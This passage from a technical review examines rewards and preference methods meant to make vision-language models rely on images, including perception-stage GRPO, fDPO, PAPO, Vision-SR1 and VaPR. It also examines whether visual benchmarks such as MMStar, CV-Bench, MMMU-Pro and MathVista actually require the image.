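The two stages also use different questions. The perception stage uses questions that the model answered correctly in all eight attempts, so that accurate descriptions don't appear alongside wrong answers. The reasoning stage uses questions that the model answered correctly in only some attempts, so that GRPO can compare correct answers with wrong ones.

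| Training of Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MathVista (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 68.2 |
| Fine-tuning on the format | 69.8 |
| Fine-tuning and perception stage | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuning and reasoning stage | 74.3 |
| Fine-tuning and both stages | 76.0 |

The perception stage adds 1.7 points over reasoning training alone. Training perception and reasoning at once, on the same data, reached only 72.7%. MathVista scores final answers, so the table doesn't show how much more accurate the descriptions became.

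A known weakness of this reward is that, without the length term, the model's responses kept getting longer during the perception stage, and some contained loops and repetitions. Responses averaged 485.6 tokens without the term and 359.2 with it. MathVista accuracy was 69.1% without the term, lower than before the stage began, and 71.4% with it.

The formula encourages long descriptions because the keyword term gives credit for what a description includes and never subtracts for false additions. "Four planes, or perhaps five or six" still contains the right number. The length term is $\min(1, 512/L)$, where $L$ is the number of tokens in the whole response, including the reasoning steps and the answer, so length lowers the reward only beyond 512 tokens. Going from 512 to 1,024 tokens lowers it by 0.05, which is as much as one more keyword adds when there are eight. When there are fewer, one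 more keyword adds more than the extra length takes away. Subtracting points for false statements would address the problem more directly than limiting length.

*Perception-R1* (2025) also rewards accurate descriptions but keeps the answer reward in the same training run. It collects reasoning with accurate visual information, extracts the visual facts as references, and uses a language model to judge whether new answers are consistent with them. It avoids using a reward model that looks at the image because the model in training might learn to exploit that reward model. However, the judge receives only text, so it can't check details that the references leave out. If the reward counts only how many reference facts an answer contains, it has the same weakness as the keyword term.

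### Separate weights for description and reasoning

Preference pairs can also distinguish seeing from reasoning. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Preference Optimization Improves Spatial Reasoning in VLMs*, divide each answer into a description and a reasoning part. Their method, fDPO, replaces DPO's single $\beta$ with one for each part:

$$L_{\text{fDPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta_d\, m_d + \beta_r\, m_r\big)$$

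Here $m_d$ is the chosen description's log-ratio minus the rejected one's, and $m_r$ is the same difference for the reasoning. Separate scores for accuracy, spatial relations and logic determine the two strengths. If $\Delta_d$ and $\Delta_r$ are the score gaps between the chosen and rejected parts, then

$$w = \sigma\big(\lambda(\Delta_r - \Delta_d)\big), \qquad \beta_r = \beta\,[1 + \alpha(2w - 1)], \qquad \beta_d = \beta\,[1 - \alpha(2w - 1)]$$

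At the best settings, $\lambda = 0.6$ and $\alpha = 0.3$, gaps of 0.5 for the description and 1.5 for the reasoning give $0.91\beta$ for the description and $1.09\beta$ for the reasoning.

Shen and colleagues found that the gap was consistently smaller for image descriptions, so their rule usually reduces the weight of those descriptions. They argue that a larger gap marks the part that is harder to learn, but it could equally mark an obvious difference that the model learns easily. The opposite weighting might work better for a model that reasons well from false descriptions.

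fDPO nevertheless did better than DPO on the benchmark. It raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score from 91.4% to 95.5% on spatial comparisons, such as which object is taller, and from 68.2% to 77.3% on estimates of sizes, distances and directions. The gains are surprisingly large given how little the weights change. In the 4-billion-parameter model, a setting that alters them by at most 10% raised accuracy on widths from 45.1% to 51.9%. Variation between training runs may explain some of the gains. The benchmark checks only final answers, so it doesn't show whether the descriptions improved.

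The scoring also gives less weight to claims hedged with words such as "approximately" or "possibly". Pairs built from these scores could therefore teach a model to hedge its mistakes instead of correcting them.

### Testing whether the answer needs the image

PAPO, the method in *Perception-Aware Policy Optimization for Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), needs no reference description. It adds an "implicit perception loss" to the GRPO objective, which encourages answers that depend on the image. The general idea is to compare the probabilities of the next word with the full image, $p$, and with the image wholly or partly hidden, $p'$:

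$$D = \sum_{k} p(k) \log \frac{p(k)}{p'(k)}$$

The sum runs over all possible words $k$. If the model gives "four" a probability of 0.7 and "six" 0.3 with the image, but 0.3 and 0.7 without it, $D$ is 0.34. $D$ is zero if the probabilities stay the same, and training rewards a larger $D$.

The measure shows that the image made a difference but not that the model read it correctly. A model that favours "six" with the image and "four" without it also has a $D$ of 0.34. The answer reward has to check correctness, and it can't always distinguish four planes from six, as the question about two equal groups shows. The model could also increase $D$ by becoming erratic whenever part of the image is missing.

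PAPO outperformed GRPO and its variant DAPO on models with 3 and 7 billion parameters. The gains were larger on questions that depend more on the image, and the models made fewer perception errors, which suggests that the models did more than react to missing images. In a comparison without the penalty for drifting from the reference model, PAPO improved on GRPO by 11.2% for the smaller model and 4.0% for the larger. PAPO applies the loss to every word, although words such as "therefore" need not depend on the image.

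*Self-Rewarding Vision-Language Model via Reasoning Decomposition* (2025) introduces Vision-SR1, which tests whether a description is sufficient. The model describes what matters in the image and then tries to answer from its own description, without the image. If $d$ is the description, $q$ the question and $a$ the correct answer, the visual reward is

$$R_{\text{vis}} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model answers } a \text{ from } q \text{ and } d \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

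This removes a common shortcut, since a vague description such as "several planes in the sky" doesn't give the model enough information to answer. But a description can be sufficient and still be false. For example, "There are six planes" earns the reward even if the count is wrong, because it leads to the correct answer about equal groups. A description can also contain the answer, and if the question gives the answer away, any description can earn the reward. Developers could correct for easy questions by subtracting the model's success rate without a description from the reward.

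The paper also proposes a measure of how often a model uses a language shortcut to answer, and reports that the visual reward lowers this rate. According to its conclusion, higher accuracy may still come partly from better use of shortcuts.

A second photograph would make both tests stricter. If the same question also comes with a picture of five planes, a model that describes six planes both times gets one of the two answers wrong.

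### Reasoning length and accuracy

Longer reasoning gives a model more room to work out a problem, but also more of its own text to rely on instead of the image. Writing out the reasoning can make a model worse at locating objects. Yan, Chen and Zou (2026), in *Start Small, Think Big*, trained a model with GRPO either to output a box directly or to write its reasoning first. The direct version reached an average IoU of 35.6% after training on 40 examples, and as high as 39.6% with more data. The reasoning version reached 34.3% with 239 examples. These training sets are very small, though, and finding an object from a description often takes little reasoning.

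They also found a correlation of −0.44 between reasoning length and reward. They explain it with a simple model in which each of $C$ steps succeeds independently with probability $p$, so all succeed with probability $p^C$. At $p = 0.98$, that probability is 82% for ten steps and 36% for fifty. The model does not account for later steps that correct earlier ones.

The correlation doesn't prove that long reasoning causes mistakes, because hard questions may cause both. Yan and colleagues themselves treat length as a sign of difficulty and order their training examples from short to long reasoning. Examples with short reasoning gave better results early in training, but those with long reasoning overtook them as the amount of data grew, which suggests that length itself isn't the problem.

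PeBR-R1 provides more direct evidence because its two runs differed only in the length term. The run with shorter outputs was more accurate. But that result concerns responses padded to collect perception rewards, and may not apply to the steps of a calculation. To separate the effect of length from that of difficulty, researchers would have to test one model on the same questions with different length limits, and count false statements about the image separately from wrong final answers.

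## What visual reasoning benchmarks show

If preference pairs without length or style cues teach a model to use the image, its scores on questions about images should rise. Wadhawan and colleagues tested this on six models from the LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL families, with 2 to 13 billion parameters. They trained each model with DPO on the 30,000 VaPR pairs for five epochs and compared its scores on ten benchmarks before and after.

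### The ten benchmarks

Four of the benchmarks test visual reasoning or knowledge:

- CV-Bench asks how many objects there are, where they are relative to each other, which of two objects is closer to the camera (depth), and which of two is closer to a third (distance). The questions follow fixed templates.
- MMStar covers coarse perception, fine-grained perception, reasoning about particular objects, logic, science and technology, and mathematics. Its designers excluded questions that language models had answered without the image, then chose the final set by hand.
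- MathVista consists of mathematical problems of many types that come with an image.
- MMMU asks college-level questions in subjects such as physics, social science and finance.

SEED-Bench is another broad test of perception and reasoning. POPE and NaturalBench are the tests used earlier to measure yes bias. The remaining three are LLaVA-in-the-Wild, ConTextual and MM-Vet, in which the model writes free-form answers and GPT-4 grades them.

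### Gains in points and in per cent

The paper reports average gains of 7% and 6% for the two LLaVA models, 5% and 3% for Qwen2-VL, and 2% and 1% for Qwen2.5-VL. These are relative gains, which can be reproduced by dividing each benchmark's gain by its starting score and averaging the ten results. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, ConTextual rose from 16.8 to 20.6, a 22.6% gain, while SEED-Bench rose from 66.2 to 66.7, a 0.8% gain. Benchmarks with low starting scores therefore have the most influence on the average.

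In points, the average gain for LLaVA-1.5-7B is

$$\frac{11.4 + 3.8 + 2.0 + 0.5 + 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.3 + 2.1 - 0.5 + 1.8}{10} = \frac{22.9}{10} \approx 2.3$$

The first three numbers are the gains on the benchmarks that GPT-4 grades. They add up to 17.2, or 75% of the total. The same calculation for all six models gives:

| Model | Average before | Gain, all ten | Gain, three graded by GPT-4 | Gain, other seven |
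|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 43.8 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 0.8 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 46.0 | 2.1 | 3.8 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 54.8 | 2.0 | 4.3 | 1.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 62.9 | 1.5 | 3.7 | 0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 61.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

The overall gain shrinks from 2.3 points for the oldest family to 0.6 for the newest. Most of that decline comes from the benchmarks that GPT-4 grades. On the other seven, every model gained between 0.5 and 1.3 points, so VaPR may have improved answers to closed questions almost as much in the newer models as in the older ones, though only slightly in both.

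The gains on free-form answers could be real. VaPR trains models to write accurate sentences, and a free-form answer gives them more chances to make a false statement than a multiple-choice question does. But AI graders can also favour longer or more informative answers, so interpreting the gains requires knowing how much the answers' length changed. The ConTextual results are particularly odd because five of the six models gained between 2.6 and 7.1 points, even though the benchmark requires reading text in images, which Wadhawan and colleagues had removed from their training data. They attribute the gains to better perception of detail, spatial reasoning and counting.

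MMMU scores hardly changed, with differences ranging from −0.8 to +0.5 points and averaging −0.2. Wadhawan and colleagues suggest that preference training makes models more truthful without adding knowledge, and may even reduce their knowledge slightly.

### Scores by skill

The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training. The first four skills are from CV-Bench and the last two from MMStar.

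| Model | Counting | Spatial relations | Depth | Distance | Fine perception | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 54.3 → 57.2 | 71.2 → 70.8 | 70.0 → 71.7 | 56.3 → 54.3 | 26.8 → 27.2 | 26.8 → 30.0 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 58.8 → 58.9 | 68.2 → 69.9 | 69.7 → 72.7 | 55.8 → 59.7 | 27.2 → 28.4 | 27.6 → 25.2 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 66.6 → 68.2 | 67.5 → 68.3 | 65.8 → 68.5 | 67.5 → 72.2 | 41.6 → 45.6 | 40.4 → 39.6 |
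| Qwen2-VL-7B | 67.0 → 66.6 | 79.5 → 81.9 | 85.5 → 82.7 | 72.8 → 76.3 | 50.4 → 51.2 | 57.2 → 58.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 68.5 → 68.9 | 74.8 → 75.1 | 78.2 → 79.3 | 66.3 → 69.2 | 46.4 → 47.2 | 60.4 → 62.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 68.5 → 69.2 | 90.0 → 90.6 | 86.7 → 86.8 | 78.5 → 81.2 | 54.0 → 55.2 | 66.4 → 68.4 |

Distance scores improved most, by 2.6 points on average, and rose for every model except LLaVA-1.5-7B. Scores for counting, the skill in the planes example, rose by 2.9 points for LLaVA-1.5-7B but by less than one point for both Qwen2.5-VL models.

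Fine perception is the only column in which all six models improved, but most of the gains are small. MMStar's scores for each skill move in steps of 0.4 points, which implies 250 questions per skill, so five of the six gains amount to one to three questions each. The two LLaVA models also started barely above the 25% expected from guessing, so their scores are weak evidence about perception.

The results for mathematics are mixed. LLaVA-1.5-13B lost 2.4 points on MMStar's mathematics questions but gained 1.6 on MathVista. Across all six models, MathVista scores rose by an average of 0.8 points.

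Wadhawan and colleagues applied the same significance test as for NaturalBench. All six overall gains on CV-Bench were significant, compared with four on MMStar, two on MathVista and none on MMMU. The evidence is therefore stronger for better spatial perception than for better mathematics.

### Fine-tuning, other datasets and less data

Three further sets of runs help show where the gains come from. The first trained the models to imitate VaPR's chosen responses, without using the rejected ones. The second trained them on SIMA or POVID pairs for the same number of steps as training on 10,000 VaPR pairs. The third used smaller amounts of VaPR data. The table gives the change in the ten-benchmark average, in points.

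| Model | Fine-tuning on chosen responses (30,000) | SIMA (10,000) | POVID (17,000) | VaPR (3,000) | VaPR (10,000) | VaPR (30,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | −1.1 | +0.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.7 | +2.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | −1.2 | −0.6 | +0.3 | +0.6 | +1.5 | +2.1 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | −6.4 | −0.6 | −0.2 | +0.6 | +1.1 | +2.0 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | −5.3 | −0.5 | −0.2 | +0.4 | +0.8 | +1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | −7.3 | – | – | −0.3 | +0.2 | +0.6 |
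| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | −8.3 | – | – | 0.0 | +0.2 | +0.6 |

Fine-tuning on the chosen responses lowered all 60 scores. Wadhawan and colleagues conclude that the gains come from comparing the two answers, not from the choice of examples. This is partly convincing, but the chosen responses come from LLaVA's 2023 training data and are worse than the answers the Qwen models already write, which probably explains part of the drop. Imitating these responses lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on LLaVA-in-the-Wild from 101.4 to 80.2.

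Fine-tuning on only the chosen responses can also help. When Shukla and colleagues did this with their pairs for questions about several images, LLaVA-1.5-7B's average on three multi-image benchmarks rose from 43.7 to 46.9. DPO on the full pairs raised it to 49.0, so fine-tuning achieved about 60% of DPO's gain without any rejected responses. The result probably differs from VaPR's because questions about several images were new to LLaVA-1.5, whereas it had already trained on the answers in VaPR.

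More VaPR data gave better results for every model, though the Qwen2.5-VL models gained nothing from 3,000 pairs, perhaps because their developers had already trained them on preference pairs. Some of the improvement may come from longer training, because each run went through its data five times. At a batch size of 32, that meant about 4,700 updates for the largest dataset and about 470 for the smallest. A larger dataset would also help a model learn a text cue, so the trend doesn't establish what the model learned.

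With equal training steps, VaPR beat POVID by 1.0 to 1.3 points, and by 0.3 to 0.7 points on the seven benchmarks that GPT-4 doesn't grade. Because the datasets differ in size, their pairs were repeated a different number of times. The paper gives a budget of 50,000 steps. If each pair counts as a step, that matches five passes through 10,000 VaPR pairs, but only about three through POVID's. The two datasets also contain different questions.

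Wadhawan and colleagues built the SIMA pairs from the same 10,000 examples, so both sides of the comparison use the same questions. But the answers, labels and kinds of mistake all differ.

None of these comparisons isolates the effects of length and style. Isolating them would require several versions of VaPR with the same questions, chosen responses and factual errors. In one version, the rejected response would be "There are six planes visible in the image". In another, it would still have six planes but add the white trails, and in a third it would be "Six planes can be seen in the image". If models trained on the first version scored higher, the cause could only be length, wording or variation between runs.

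### Results from other teams

Comparing scores across papers can't replace that experiment, because differences in testing can be larger than the gains from training. Wadhawan and colleagues report that LLaVA-1.5-7B trained on POVID scores 33.3 on MMStar, while Shukla and colleagues report 36.2. The higher figure would put POVID ahead of VaPR, which scored 34.7.

Some models probably also scored low because they didn't answer in the required format. LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 62.1% on CV-Bench before RLHF training, but LLaVA-RLHF scored 35.1%, below the 41.8% expected from random guessing.

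Shukla and colleagues tested preference training on a newer family of models, though they did not replicate VaPR's method. Training on their pairs raised the average score on multi-image benchmarks by 1.8 points for Qwen3-VL-2B and 2.5 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The gain for Qwen3-VL-2B is uncertain because one of their tables gives the model a different starting score and appears to swap two benchmarks. On MMStar, where each question has a single image, both models gained only 0.2 points, or about three questions in 1,500. Preference training helped these newer models with the kind of task in the pairs, but the improvement hardly carried over to ordinary visual questions.

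### What a model can learn from the questions alone

A higher score on a visual benchmark is evidence of better perception only if the questions require the image. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) checked whether they do with a version of the text-only test. They divided each benchmark into five parts and trained Qwen2-7B, a language model without vision, on the questions, answer options and correct answers of four parts. They then tested it on the fifth, and repeated the process so that every question was answered by a model that hadn't trained on it.

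The Qwen2-7B figures below are the average probability, in per cent, that the model gave to the correct option. The GPT-4o figures are ordinary accuracy without images.

| Benchmark | Qwen2-7B, untrained | Qwen2-7B, trained on the other parts | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 44.8 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | – |
| MMMU (multiple choice) | 34.2 | 33.6 | 52.3 |

Removing the images from CV-Bench is not enough to test whether the benchmark requires them. GPT-4o did little better than chance without them, but the trained text model found patterns in the questions. In the depth questions, for example, books are the closer object in 60 of 64 cases, and a bookcase is the closer object in none of 42. The text model's gain varied between about 13 and 18 points across repeated runs.

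On MMMU, by contrast, training on the questions taught the model almost nothing, but GPT-4o answered half of them using knowledge from its earlier training. Images add little for some models. LLaVA-OneVision-7B, for example, scored only 6.7 points higher with images than without. This may be another reason VaPR hardly affected MMMU scores, since better perception can help only when the answer depends on the image.

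Of the three benchmarks, MMStar gives the best evidence of visual ability, because Qwen2-7B scored at chance on it before training and about 5 points higher afterward. VaPR's gains on MMStar were small, however.

The models that Wadhawan and colleagues tested had not trained on CV-Bench's answers, but they could still have learned some of its patterns from similar data. Brown and colleagues showed how much a model can gain from such patterns on VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning about videos of indoor scenes. They fine-tuned LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 new questions made from the benchmark's templates. Its score rose by 20.4 points with the video, from 36.7 to 57.1, and by 18.8 points without it, from 25.9 to 44.7.

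With the 54% of questions that were easiest to guess from answer statistics removed, the gains were 17.4 points with the video and 11.7 without. Removing the same number at random did not widen the model's advantage from seeing the video. VaPR's questions do not come from CV-Bench's templates, so any similar effect on its CV-Bench results should be much smaller. However, its gains on CV-Bench were only 0.6 to 2.5 points, and slightly better guessing could account for some of that.

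### Frontier models without images

Stronger language models can answer more visual questions from the text alone. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 on six image and video benchmarks, three of them medical. They asked each question as usual but left out the image, without mentioning that it was missing. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy.

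This share includes lucky guesses. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 answered 829 of 1,730 questions correctly without images (47.9%) and scored 76.0% with them, so it kept 63% of its accuracy. The questions have four options, so guessing alone would give 25%. After subtracting that from both scores, the share is

$$\frac{47.9 - 25}{76.0 - 25} \approx 45\%$$

That is still high for a benchmark whose designers had already removed questions that language models could answer from the text.

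The wording of the prompt affects how well a model does without the image. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked it to guess, its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse in 23 of 30 subjects and better in five. Benchmark designers who filter questions by asking a model to guess may therefore keep many that it could answer without the image.

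Asadi and colleagues then removed every question that GPT-5.1 or either Gemini model had answered correctly without the image. This left 428 of MMMU-Pro's questions, a quarter of the total. Guessing also inflates the number removed. If every question required the image and the three models guessed independently, at least one would be right on

$$1 - 0.75^3 \approx 58\%$$

of the questions. The actual 75% shows that text helps, but not that three quarters of the benchmark is flawed.

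On the remaining questions, the models scored 67.1% (GPT-5.1), 68.2% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) and 72.8% (Gemini 3 Pro) with images. None of them had answered these questions correctly without the image, so they must have used it for many of their answers. On MicroVQA, a test with microscope images, the same filter reduced their scores from more than 60% to between 15% and 23%. The filter also keeps questions that are hard for other reasons, so poor perception can't explain the whole drop. But the contrast suggests that a model's use of images in one field poorly predicts its use of them in another.

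### Blank images on MathVista

Zhang and colleagues tested the Qwen2.5-VL models in the VaPR experiment on MathVista with the images blanked out. They compared ordinary GRPO training with training on blank and random images.

| Model | With image (%) | Blank image (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 51.4 | 28.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B after GRPO | 58.4 | 28.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 67.0 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B after GRPO | 70.0 | 33.4 |

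Blanking the images roughly halved both models' accuracy. Training improved the 3B model by 7.0 points with images but only 0.7 without, so its gain depended on having the image at test time. The 7B model gained 3.0 points with images and 2.7 without, keeping much of its gain when the images were blanked, as it did in its average over four benchmarks.

VaPR raised the 7B model's MathVista score by 1.2 points, from 58.6 to 59.8. Without blank-image scores from before and after training, one can't tell which of these two patterns the gain follows. The two papers' starting scores for the same model also differ by 8.4 points, seven times the gain.
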